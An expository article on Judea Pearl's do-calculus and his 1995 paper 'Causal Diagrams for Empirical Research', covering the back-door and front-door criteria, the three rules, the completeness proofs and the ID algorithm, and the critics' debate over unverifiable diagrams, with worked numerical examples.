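# Judea Pearl's do-calculus and the 1995 paper "Causal Diagrams for Empirical Research"

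## Causal diagrams and the back-door and front-door criteria

Do-calculus is a set of three mathematical rules for working out the effect of an action from observational data, which are collected without an experimenter intervening. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the rules in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1995. They are part of causal inference, the study of how to learn from data what would happen if something were changed, and they apply to a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. The same paper presents two simpler tests, the back-door and front-door criteria, which are enough in many cases and require only inspecting the diagram.

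Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, asks when one can compute the effect of an action from nonexperimental data. His opening example, which he takes from the statistician William Cochran, is a study of soil fumigants and oat yields in which farmers choose which plots to fumigate, based partly on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. If plots with more eelworms get more fumigant, a comparison of treated and untreated plots mixes the effect of the fumigant with the effect of the worms, and a larger sample does not remove this bias.

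### Structural equations and diagrams

Probabilities alone contain no information about the effects of actions. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a disease and its symptom. Even a complete table of how often the two occur together would not show whether suppressing the symptom cures the disease. A researcher has to add the assumption that the disease causes the symptom, which ordinary algebra expresses poorly. In the equation y = βx + u, x is the severity of the disease, y is the severity of the symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease.

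A structural equation removes the ambiguity by convention. It is a function that sets one variable from its direct causes and a random disturbance, so the values on the right determine the value on the left, not the reverse. Pearl allows the function to take any form, such as a straight line or a threshold, and the results below still hold. But he does assume that each equation represents a separate mechanism, so changing one equation leaves the others unchanged.

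A causal diagram represents a system of equations as a graph. An arrow from A to B means that A may directly affect B, so A appears in the equation for B. The arrows may not form a cycle. Most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows, because omitting an arrow assumes that the direct effect is zero, whereas drawing one assumes very little, since the effect may still turn out to be zero. Some variables may be hidden, meaning unmeasured. A dashed link called a confounding arc joins two variables that share a hidden cause, and omitting the arc assumes that they share none.

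In terms of these equations, do(x) means setting X to x from outside by deleting the equation for X, replacing X with the constant x in the remaining equations, and changing nothing else. The 1995 paper writes this as x with a check mark over it. On the diagram, it amounts to erasing every arrow into X. P(y|do(x)) is the probability that Y = y in the altered system, while P(y|x) is the probability that Y = y among cases where X happened to equal x. These can differ greatly. For example, observing that a patient has no pain makes a disease that causes pain less likely. But removing the pain with a painkiller doesn't change the probability of disease, because it deletes the equation for pain and leaves the equation for the disease alone.

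The same deletion has a simple effect on the probabilities. If the disturbances are independent of one another, the probability of any full set of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes. For a diagram in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y, the product is

P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x,z).

The action do(x) removes the equation for X, so the factor P(x|z) drops out and the others remain:

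P(y, z|do(x)) = P(z) P(y|x,z).

This is the truncated product formula, and it holds for diagrams of any size.

Little of this was new in 1995. The geneticist Sewall Wright had combined linear equations with path diagrams in 1921. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the idea of simulating an action by altering an equation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo. In 1943, Haavelmo added an adjustable spending term to the equation for national income to represent a government that holds income fixed. By Pearl's account, Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, went further and removed the equation entirely. James Robins arrived at a formula equivalent to the truncated product, his g-formula, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out the version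 with erased arrows in 1993. These methods give a complete answer when the investigator has measured every direct cause of X. In the fumigant study, one of those causes is last year's eelworm population, so the truncated product contains terms that nobody can estimate. Pearl's own contribution starts with this problem.

### When the data fix the answer

A causal effect P(y|do(x)) is identifiable if the diagram and the distribution of the observed variables uniquely determine it. This means that any two systems of equations that fit the diagram and generate the same observed distribution also give the same P(y|do(x)). Pearl restricts the definition to positive distributions, in which every combination of observed values has nonzero probability. The formula that expresses an identifiable effect in terms of observed probabilities is its estimand.

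An effect is not identifiable if two systems fit the same diagram and produce the same observational data but differ in that effect. Suppose that X and Y take the values 0 and 1, and that the diagram has both an arrow from X to Y and a confounding arc between them. In the data, X is 1 half the time, and Y matches X in 90 per cent of cases, whichever value X has. Y may copy X with a 10 per cent error rate, in which case P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.9. Alternatively, a hidden coin toss may set X exactly and Y with a 10 per cent error rate, while X has no effect on Y, in which case P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.5. Both systems fit the diagram and produce the same distribution of X and Y, so distinguishing them requires a further assumption or a further measurement, not more of the same data.

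Telling the favourable diagrams from the hopeless ones requires a way to read off which variables are independent of which. The test is d-separation. It examines each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and asks whether the variables whose values are known block it. What matters is how the path runs through each variable along the way:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes from A to C until one knows B. Once the amount of tar in a person's lungs is known, a smoking habit that works only through tar has nothing to add about cancer.
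- In a fork, A ← B → C, the common cause B makes A and C go together, and knowing B again breaks the connection. Fever and cough occur together because influenza causes both.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is closed to begin with, and knowing B, or any descendant of B (a variable reachable from B along the arrows), opens it. Two fair coins are independent, but anyone who learns that at least one landed tails, and then sees heads on one of them, knows the other.

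A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is outside S and has no descendant in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given S in every distribution that the diagram can generate. Data can therefore contradict a diagram. For example, the chain Z → X → Y implies that Z and Y are independent given X, and a large enough sample can refute that, although it usually cannot test a single missing arrow in isolation.

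### The back-door criterion

A back-door path between X and Y is one that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths carry association that has nothing to do with the effect of X, since an action on X would erase the arrow they start with. A set of measured variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion relative to X and Y if no member of Z is a descendant of X and if Z blocks every back-door path between them. Then the effect is identifiable, and

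P(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|x,z) P(z),

where Σz means adding up over all values of z. Statisticians call this adjusting for Z: find the probability of Y within each group that shares a value of Z, then average the groups by their share of the whole population. An unadjusted comparison averages the same group figures, but with the weights P(z|x), the make-up of the people who happened to get x. The weights are the whole difference between the two.

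They can be enough to turn a conclusion around. Suppose that Z = 1 marks a severe illness and Z = 0 a mild one, that X = 1 means taking a drug, and that Y = 1 means recovery. Half of all patients are severe cases. Doctors give the drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, and the recovery rates are these:

| | Severe (Z = 1) | Mild (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
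| No drug (X = 0) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Among 1,000 patients, 500 take the drug: 400 severe cases, of whom 160 recover, and 100 mild cases, of whom 90 recover. That is 250 recoveries, a rate of 0.50. Of the 500 who go without, 100 are severe and 20 of those recover, while 400 are mild and 280 recover, for a rate of 0.60. The drug looks harmful. Yet severity is the only common cause in the diagram, so it blocks the single back-door path X ← Z → Y, and adjustment gives

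P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65,

P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45.

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, as it does within each group. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The arithmetic does not show which comparison to trust. If Z were an effect of the drug, the same table would need a different analysis, and only the diagram distinguishes the two cases.

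Adjusting for every measured variable can introduce bias, because adjustment can open some paths as well as block others, so the choice of variables depends on the diagram. In a slightly simplified version of an example in Pearl's 2009 survey, Z3 is a cause of both X and Y, and two further variables feed into it along the path X ← Z1 → Z3 ← Z2 → Y. Adjusting for Z3 alone blocks X ← Z3 → Y but opens the longer path, on which Z3 is a collider. Adjusting for Z3 together with either Z1 or Z2 blocks both. Statisticians already had a condition for valid adjustment called ignorability, which requires that, within each group defined by the adjustment variables, the treatment people received is independent of how they would have fared under each treatment. Pearl presents the back-door criterion as an equivalent that is easier to judge, because it can be checked mechanically on a diagram without reasoning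 about hypothetical outcomes. He also notes that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had an equivalent but more complicated graphical test.

The back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary for valid adjustment. In *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) give the example of a drug X that influences later alcohol abuse Z, which occurs too late to affect the outcome Y. Z fails the criterion because it is a descendant of X, but adjusting for it does no harm because Z is independent of Y given X. Their replacement criterion forbids only descendants of variables, other than X itself, that lie on a causal path from X to Y, and requires the adjustment set to block every non-causal path. They prove that adjustment is valid exactly when this condition holds. The difference between the criteria can matter in practice. According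 to *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018), in some diagrams every valid adjustment set fails the back-door criterion, so a user relying on it would wrongly conclude that adjustment was impossible.

### The front-door criterion

Sometimes adjustment really is impossible. If a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, the path X ← U → Y stays open whatever one measures elsewhere. The front-door criterion rescues some of these cases by means of a variable on the way from X to Y. A set Z satisfies it if

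1. Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y;
2. no open back-door path connects X and Z;
3. X blocks every back-door path between Z and Y.

The effect is then identifiable, and its estimand is

P(y|do(x)) = Σz P(z|x) Σx' P(y|x',z) P(x').

The symbol x' ranges over the values of X, while x is the value that the action imposes. The formula combines two adjustments. Nothing confounds X and Z, so the effect of X on Z is P(z|x). The effect of Z on Y is confounded through Z ← X ← U → Y, but adjusting for X blocks this path, so the back-door formula gives P(y|do(z)) = Σx' P(y|x',z) P(x'). Since X affects Y only through Z, multiplying the two results and summing over z gives the effect of X on Y.

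The disappearance of U looks a little like sleight of hand, so the algebra is worth seeing. For the diagram with X → Z → Y and a hidden U behind X and Y, the truncated product gives

P(y|do(x)) = Σz P(z|x) Σu P(y|z,u) P(u).

We can expand P(u) over the values of X, such as smoking status: P(u) = Σx' P(u|x') P(x'). By d-separation, Z is independent of U given X, so P(u|x') = P(u|x',z). Likewise, Y is independent of X given Z and U, so P(y|z,u) = P(y|x',z,u). Summing P(y|x',z,u) P(u|x',z) over u gives P(y|x',z), which doesn't contain U. Do-calculus gives the same formula without using any terms in U.

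Pearl's illustration is smoking (X), tar deposits in the lungs (Z) and lung cancer (Y), with a hidden genotype U that might both cause cancer and induce a craving for nicotine. Let half the population smoke, and let 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have tar deposits. The cancer rates, all invented, are as follows:

| | No tar (Z = 0) | Tar (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
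| Smokers (X = 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The raw cancer rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38 among smokers and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12 among non-smokers, a difference of 0.26. For the causal effect, start with tar. Averaging over smokers and non-smokers in equal parts, the cancer rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35 if everybody has tar and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 if nobody has. Then bring in smoking:

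P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.33,

P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.17.

Smoking raises the risk by 0.16, and the other 0.10 of the raw difference comes from the genotype.

Because the figures are invented, we can also invent a genotype that produces them and check the result. Suppose half the population carries it, and 75 per cent of carriers and 25 per cent of non-carriers smoke. Suppose also that the cancer risk is 0.05 with neither tar nor the genotype, 0.25 with one of them and 0.45 with both. These numbers reproduce the whole table, and the cancer rate differs by 0.16 between making everyone smoke and preventing everyone from smoking. A genotype that completely determined who smokes and added 0.1 to the risk would reproduce the same table and also give 0.16. This illustrates identifiability, because the effect of smoking is the same under both genotypes although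 the data cannot distinguish them. The data must include some non-smokers with tar and some smokers without it, because otherwise part of the table would be blank.

### Adjusting for what the treatment affects

The front-door criterion conflicted with the textbooks because it uses tar, a consequence of smoking. Pearl cites authorities from David Cox in 1958 to John Pratt and Robert Schlaifer in 1988 who warned researchers never to adjust for a variable that the treatment affects. The tar example shows a good reason for the warning. Ordinary adjustment for tar compares smokers and non-smokers who have the same deposits. It gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 for smokers and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 for non-smokers. The difference of 0.10 is due entirely to the genotype, so adjustment has removed the whole effect of smoking without reducing the bias.

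Pearl's back-door criterion excludes descendants of X because adjusting for them can bias the estimated effect. He disagreed with the further inference that such variables are useless for estimating a total effect and need not be measured. In the front-door diagram, tar is the one measurement that makes the effect of smoking on lung cancer computable, provided that the adjustment is done in two stages instead of one.

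Robins's 1986 paper on exposures that continue over years set a precedent. In a study of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, leaving the job ends exposure, and disabled workers, who are more likely to die, tend to leave. If past exposure also affects a risk factor such as disability, standard analyses can understate the harm whether or not they adjust for that factor. Using his method, Robins found that arsenic increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, which the standard methods had failed to detect. The front-door criterion extended the use of variables affected by treatment to a treatment given once, with an unmeasured confounder.

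Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, call the front-door criterion's requirement of an unconfounded variable that carries the whole effect stringent, and they relax it by using measured proxies for the mediator's hidden confounders. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, show that the front-door formula can remain correct in some diagrams that violate the two conditions on back-door paths, but they prove that Z must intercept every directed path from X to Y. In their counterexample, X affects Y only by a route that bypasses Z, so the formula gives P(y) for every x, which implies no effect however large the true one is. Pearl stated the same condition for his own example, saying that one must believe smoking causes lung cancer only through tar. Some contributors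 to the discussion published with his 1995 paper doubted the example.

*Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) still describes applications of the front-door criterion to real data as limited, with some recent ones in epidemiology. In one, researchers wanted to estimate the effect of sending a mobile stroke unit, an ambulance equipped to treat strokes on the spot. They couldn't use the back-door criterion because nobody had recorded how crews decided whether to wait for the unit, so they used the front-door criterion, with the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator.

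## The three rules of do-calculus and the proofs that they are complete

The back-door and front-door criteria each apply to one pattern in a diagram, and some identifiable effects fit neither. With do-calculus, one derives an estimand by rewriting P(y|do(x)) step by step, as in algebra, until no do(x) or other action is left.

### The rules

Let X, Y, Z and W be disjoint sets of variables, where X and W may be empty. P(y|do(x),z,w) is the probability that Y = y after an action sets X to x, among the cases that then have Z = z and W = w. Each rule is an equation that holds if an altered diagram satisfies a d-separation condition. A confounding arc stands for arrows from a hidden cause, so deleting the arrows into a variable also deletes its arcs, while deleting the arrows out of it leaves them in place.

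Rule 1 adds or drops an observation:

P(y|do(x),z,w) = P(y|do(x),w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X. Setting X leaves a smaller system of equations whose disturbances are still independent, so d-separation works on the altered diagram just as it did on the original.

Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y|do(x),do(z),w) = P(y|do(x),z,w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and out of Z. With the arrows out of Z gone, only back-door paths can connect Z to Y. If X and W block them all, any association that Z has with Y comes from its effect, and it makes no difference whether someone set Z or merely saw it. In a randomised trial, for example, nothing but chance determines the treatment, so P(y|do(z)) = P(y|z).

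Rule 3 adds or drops an action:

P(y|do(x),do(z),w) = P(y|do(x),w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and into Z(W). Here Z(W) is the part of Z that is not an ancestor of W, meaning that no directed path leads from it to W once the arrows into X are gone. When W is empty, Z(W) is the whole of Z, and the test comes down to whether Z has a directed path to Y that avoids X.

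Rule 3 would be false without the restriction to Z(W). Suppose that a disease Y causes a fever Z, and a thermometer reading W records the fever. If a drug sets the temperature to normal, the reading carries no information about the disease, so P(y|do(z),w) = P(y). Without the drug, the reading is informative, and P(y|w) differs from P(y). If the rule deleted the arrow from Y to Z, Y would be unconnected to anything, and the rule would wrongly allow do(z) to be dropped. Rule 3 keeps that arrow because Z is an ancestor of W, so Y and Z stay connected and the rule does not allow do(z) to be dropped.

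### Deriving the front-door formula

In the front-door diagram, X → Z → Y with a hidden U behind X and Y, Pearl builds the effect of X on Y from two smaller effects. The effect of smoking on tar takes one step:

P(z|do(x)) = P(z|x) (Rule 2).

Without the arrow out of X, the only path between X and Z is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collider at Y blocks it.

For the effect of tar on cancer, Rule 2 does not apply directly, because Z ← X ← U → Y is an open back-door path. Ordinary probability brings X into the expression:

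P(y|do(z)) = Σx' P(y|x',do(z)) P(x'|do(z)).

Both factors now simplify:

P(x'|do(z)) = P(x') (Rule 3),

P(y|x',do(z)) = P(y|x',z) (Rule 2).

Rule 3 applies because tar (Z) has no effect on smoking (X), and Rule 2 applies because X blocks the back-door path from Z to Y. Together they give P(y|do(z)) = Σx' P(y|x',z) P(x').

It remains to combine the two effects. Again by ordinary probability,

P(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|z,do(x)) P(z|do(x)).

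The second factor is P(z|x), from the first step. No rule removes do(x) from the first factor as it stands, so the derivation adds an action in order to remove one:

P(y|z,do(x)) = P(y|do(z),do(x)) (Rule 2),

P(y|do(z),do(x)) = P(y|do(z)) (Rule 3).

The exchange is valid because deleting the arrows into X and out of Z leaves no path between Z and Y. The deletion is valid because X affects Y only through Z, which the action do(z) already holds fixed. Substitution gives the front-door formula,

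P(y|do(x)) = Σz P(z|x) Σx' P(y|x',z) P(x').

Researchers can also use the rules to replace an impractical experiment with an easier one. In Pearl's example, they want to know the effect of cholesterol (X) on heart disease (Y), but can control only people's diet (Z). If diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, Rule 3 gives P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x),do(z)). If cholesterol and heart disease also share no hidden cause once diet is under control, Rule 2 turns this into P(y|x,do(z)), which a diet trial can estimate. The trial is useful when diet shares hidden causes with both cholesterol and heart disease. Adjusting for diet would then open a path through those causes, whereas randomising diet removes the arrows from them to diet.

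### An effect that no method can recover

The smallest diagram in which no method can identify the effect of X on Y is the bow, which has an arrow from X to Y and a confounding arc between them. In the earlier coin-toss example, which had this diagram, the hidden cause could account for a strong association. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, give a pair of models in which it can mask an effect instead, shown here with a little noise added so that every combination of values can occur. Both models set X equal to a hidden fair coin U. In model A, Y is X xor U, which is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they agree. In model B, Y is 0. Each model then flips Y with probability 0.1.

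Since X always equals U in the observed data, X xor U is always 0, and both models generate the same distribution. X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 in 10 per cent of cases whatever X is. The action do(X=1) breaks the link between X and U. In model A, Y then depends on a coin toss, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.5, while in model B it is still 0.1. X may therefore have a large effect on Y even when the two are not associated in the data, because the hidden variable can exactly cancel that effect.

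A bow also prevents the effect of X on Y from being identified when it is part of a larger diagram. Suppose researchers randomly assign a treatment, but patients decide whether to take it for reasons that also affect their recovery. The assignment Z adds an arrow Z → X to the bow, where X is the treatment taken and Y is recovery. If Y depends linearly on X, dividing the association of Z with Y by that of Z with X gives the slope. Pearl notes that without such an assumption, the data only put bounds on the effect.

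### The question left open in 1995

Deriving an effect with the rules proves that it is identifiable, but failing to find a derivation doesn't prove that it isn't, since a later attempt might succeed. Pearl wrote in 1995 that it was still unknown whether the three rules could derive every identifiable effect. A proof that they could would have to show that, for every effect in every diagram, there is either a derivation or a pair of models like the two above.

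Two teams independently proved in 2006 that the rules are complete: Ilya Shpitser and Pearl in Los Angeles, and Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta at the University of South Carolina. Both relied on Jin Tian's earlier work on dividing a diagram into c-components. Two observed variables belong to the same c-component if a path made up only of confounding arcs connects them. A variable without confounding arcs forms a c-component by itself.

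The observed distribution is a product with one factor for each c-component, and each factor is the effect of all the other variables on that component. In the front-door diagram the components are {X, Y} and {Z}, so

P(x,y,z) = P(x,y|do(z)) P(z|do(x,y)).

Both factors can be computed from the data. The variables are first ordered so that causes come before effects. Each factor is then the product of the probabilities of its component's variables, each conditional on all earlier variables. The factor for {X, Y} is P(x) P(y|x,z), and the factor for {Z} is P(z|x). This extends the truncated product formula from single variables to groups, and it works with hidden causes because each one directly affects variables in only one group.

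### The ID algorithm and the hedge

Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, turned this factorisation into a procedure called the ID algorithm. It takes a diagram, an observed distribution and an effect P(y|do(x)), and it works as follows:

1. If there is no action, sum the distribution to get P(y) and stop.
2. Discard every variable that is not an ancestor of Y.
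3. If any variable outside X has no influence on Y once X is set, add an action on it.
4. Take X out of the diagram and divide the rest into c-components. If there are several, write the effect as a product of one factor per component, summed over the variables outside X and Y, and run the algorithm on each factor.
5. If there is only one component, S, and the whole current diagram including X is also a single c-component, report failure.
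6. If S is a c-component of the current diagram, no arc joins it to X. Multiply the probabilities of its members, each given all earlier variables, and sum over the members outside Y.
7. Otherwise S lies inside a larger c-component S′ that contains part of X. Compute the factor for S′ as in step 6, and start again with S′ as the whole diagram and that factor as its distribution.

For the front-door diagram, step 4 gives Σz P(z|do(x,y)) P(y|do(x,z)). In the first factor, step 2 discards Y and step 6 gives P(z|x). In the second factor, Y lies inside the component {X, Y}, so step 7 keeps only these two variables, with the distribution P(x') P(y|x',z). The only arrow out of X led to Z, so X is no longer an ancestor of Y, and step 2 sums X out to give Σx' P(y|x',z) P(x'). In the bow, {X, Y} is the whole diagram and X still points to Y, so the algorithm stops at step 5.

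Whenever it stops there, the diagram contains a hedge, which is an inner group of variables inside an outer group. Confounding arcs connect the members of each group, and arrows within each group lead from every member to the same set of final variables, called the roots. The outer group includes at least one variable from X, but the inner group includes none. The roots influence Y by paths that avoid X. In the bow, the inner group is {Y} and the outer group is {X, Y}.

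A hedge can occur without a bow. Suppose X → Z1 → Y and Z2 → Y, with confounding arcs between X and Z2 and between Z2 and Z1. The inner group is {Z1, Z2} and the outer group is {X, Z1, Z2}. Let U1 and U2 be hidden fair coins, with X = U1, and let Y be 1 if Z1 and Z2 match. In one model, Z1 = X xor U2 and Z2 = U1 xor U2. In the other, Z1 and Z2 both equal U2. In both models' observed data, Z1 and Z2 always match and are independent of X. After do(X=1), they match half the time in the first model and always in the second, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. Adding small random errors to Z1, Z2 and Y makes every combination possible, and the two probabilities still differ.

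Shpitser and Pearl use the same construction for any hedge. An effect is therefore not identifiable whenever a hedge exists for it, and the algorithm fails only on effects that no other method could recover.

The last part of the proof translates the algorithm's successful steps into do-calculus. Steps 2 and 3 use Rule 3 to drop or add actions that have no effect on the variables in question. The factorisation in steps 4, 6 and 7 uses Rule 3 to drop actions on later variables, Rule 2 to turn the remaining actions into observations, and ordinary probability to multiply the results. So if an effect is identifiable, the algorithm finds its estimand, and its steps amount to a do-calculus derivation.

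A corollary in the 2006 paper, repeated in the 2008 paper, wrongly stated that an effect is identifiable exactly when no hedge exists for any part of the action on any part of the outcome. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gives a counterexample, which he credits to Ema Perkovic, with two treatments A1 and A2 and a variable W that influences Y only through the treatments. If only A2 is set, W still influences Y through A1, and {W, Y} and {W, Y, A2} form a hedge. Setting both treatments removes W's influence on Y, and the joint effect is identifiable, contrary to the corollary. The corrected criterion is based on hedges for the full action, and the algorithm needed no change.

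### Huang and Valtorta's proof

Huang and Valtorta write Q[S] for the effect of all the other observed variables on a group S, so that Q of the full set is simply the observed distribution. Their algorithm relies on two lemmas from Tian and Pearl:

- If a group contains a smaller group that includes all its own ancestors within the larger one, summing Q of the larger group over the other variables gives Q of the smaller.
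- Q of any group is the product of the Qs of its c-components, and each of these can be computed from Q of the group.

To find P(y|do(x)), the algorithm removes X from the diagram and splits Y and the variables that still influence it into c-components. Each lies inside a c-component of the full diagram, whose Q can be computed from the data. The algorithm then applies the two lemmas in turn to shrink the larger component towards the smaller one. It fails if every variable left in the larger component is an ancestor of the smaller one, because then it has no variable to sum out. Huang and Valtorta (2006) prove in *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks* that an effect is not identifiable when this happens.

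*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, which appeared the same year, reduces both lemmas to the rules. The proof of the first lemma removes variables one at a time, starting with the last in causal order. An action on such a variable cannot affect the earlier ones, so Rule 3 allows this step, and the variable's probabilities sum to 1. The proof of the second builds up the group one variable at a time. Rule 3 removes actions on the newest variable, and Rule 2 turns observations of variables in other c-components into actions. Unlike Shpitser and Pearl's proof, this one applies directly to diagrams in which hidden variables may have any number of causes and effects, without first converting them into arcs between pairs.

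### Simpler versions of the rules

Rule 1 never appears in that argument, and Huang and Valtorta show that it is redundant. If a diagram passes the test for Rule 1, it also passes the tests for Rules 2 and 3, since deleting more arrows can only separate more variables. Rule 2 can therefore turn the observation z into do(z), and Rule 3 can then remove do(z).

Rule 3 can lose its awkward Z(W). Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, state it without W:

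P(y|do(x),do(z)) = P(y|do(x))

if no directed path leads from Z to Y except through X. In other words, an action affects only what lies downstream of it. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, had proved that this version, with the other two rules, is equivalent to Pearl's set. The newer rules use one kind of graph in place of Pearl's three. It splits each variable acted upon into the value it would naturally have taken and the value the action imposes. Since both values appear, the rules also cover questions that do(x) cannot express, such as how patients who chose a drug would have fared without it.

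*The ID Algorithm Reformulated via Fixing* (Richardson, 2022) gives a shorter form of the algorithm that removes variables one at a time. A variable can be removed, or is "fixable", if none of its descendants shares its c-component. Fixing it deletes the arrows into it. In the front-door diagram, X is not fixable at first because its descendant Y is in the same c-component. Fixing Z deletes the arrow from X to Z, so Y is no longer a descendant of X and X becomes fixable. Shpitser points out that the search never has to backtrack, because fixing one variable never makes another harder to fix.

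### What "complete" covers

The 2006 theorems assume that the researcher knows the diagram and the full distribution of the observed variables, and they allow the structural equations to take any form. Under these conditions, if the rules cannot derive an estimand, none exists. The theorems do not address errors caused by sampling or by a diagram that wrongly omits an arrow. Stronger assumptions can still yield an estimand where the rules cannot, as the straight-line example above shows.

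The result also extends to conditional effects, P(y|do(x),z), which matter when decisions depend on what has happened so far. A doctor who chooses a second treatment after seeing test results needs to know its effect among patients with those results. Conditioning can make an effect identifiable or unidentifiable. In X → Z → Y with an arc between X and Z, the bow makes the effect of X on Y unidentifiable, but P(y|do(x),z) = P(y|z) because X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. If the arrow between Z and Y is reversed, X has no effect on Y and P(y|do(x)) = P(y), but P(y|do(x),z) is not identifiable.

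Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, also from 2006, solves the general case by using Rule 2 to turn as many observations as possible into actions. The paper proves that the order of these exchanges doesn't matter. The ID algorithm then finds the joint effect on Y and the remaining observations, and a division gives the conditional effect. If the algorithm fails on the joint effect, the conditional effect is not identifiable either, so the rules are complete for conditional effects too.

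All these proofs establish completeness through a particular algorithm. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give what they believe is the first general definition of completeness that does not depend on an algorithm. Under this definition, do-calculus is complete for a class of problems if its rules and standard probability steps can reduce every identifiable effect in the class to an expression in the available distributions. They confirm that the 2006 results satisfy this definition, but prove that the rules are incomplete when the data come from several partial sources.

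## The discussion published with the 1995 paper

In 1995 Pearl named two limits of his method, which the later completeness proofs did not remove. Researchers usually cannot use observational data to test the causal assumptions in a diagram. The analysis also ignores sampling error, so deriving an estimand is only a first step towards an estimate with a confidence interval.

Sampling error can matter a lot. In the invented smoking figures, only 10 per cent of non-smokers have tar. A survey of 100 people, half of them smokers, would include about five such non-smokers, and one more cancer case among them would raise the estimated effect of smoking from 0.16 to 0.24. Statisticians have since developed estimators with confidence intervals for the front-door formula and others. The other limit is harder to remove, and most of the nine commentaries that *Biometrika* printed with the paper touched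 on it.

The commentators admired the mathematics. Robins called the graphical rules "remarkable and path-breaking" and said they went far beyond his own results. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth described them as a powerful computational scheme. The economist Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin were among the sharpest critics, but they too called the paper an innovative contribution.

### Who vouches for the diagram?

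Pearl had written that his notation gave causal assumptions a clear empirical interpretation. David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed if this meant that the paper stated precisely what a researcher must assume, but not if it meant that researchers now had a way to check those assumptions. Philip Dawid, another statistician, added that finding out what an intervention changes and what it leaves alone is typically a major scientific undertaking. He warned that Pearl had written so little about this work that readers might think it unimportant.

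Adding one arrow to the diagram in Pearl's opening example makes the effect of the fumigant unidentifiable. In his diagram, birds eat eelworms but have no direct effect on the oats. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, added an arrow from birds to yield, since birds may eat the seeds, to illustrate how hard it is to defend a missing arrow. Last year's eelworms affect both the farmers' choices about fumigation and the number of birds, and nobody measured the eelworms or the birds. If birds also affect the yield, then fumigation and yield share a hidden cause. Fumigation also affects the yield directly, so the two variables form a bow.

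Paul Rosenbaum, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, took his example from a real trial. The Coronary Drug Project randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood lipids. Five-year mortality differed between patients who took their pills and patients who did not:

| | Good compliers | Poor compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15% | 25% |
| Placebo | 15% | 28% |

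Rosenbaum drew a chain from assignment to the amount of clofibrate consumed to survival, and argued that Pearl's front-door theorem would then wrongly suggest that clofibrate prolongs life. Total mortality was similar in the clofibrate and placebo groups, and patients who faithfully took the placebo had the same survival advantage, evidently because people who take their pills differ in other ways from people who don't.

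Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong diagram. Patients decided for themselves whether to take the pills, so the diagram needs a confounding arc between consumption and survival, and with that arc the effect is not identifiable. He added, correctly, that the chain conflicts with the reported data. In the chain, survival depends only on how much clofibrate a patient consumed, and the placebo group consumed none. If the drug worked, that group's mortality should have been at least as high as that of the poor compliers on clofibrate, 25 per cent of whom died. But its total mortality was close to the whole clofibrate group's, which must lie between 15 and 25 per cent.

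So the example does not refute the theorem. However, the evidence against the chain came from the placebo group. A study of clofibrate patients alone would not have produced that evidence, because any pattern in two variables is compatible with an arrow between them and no arc.

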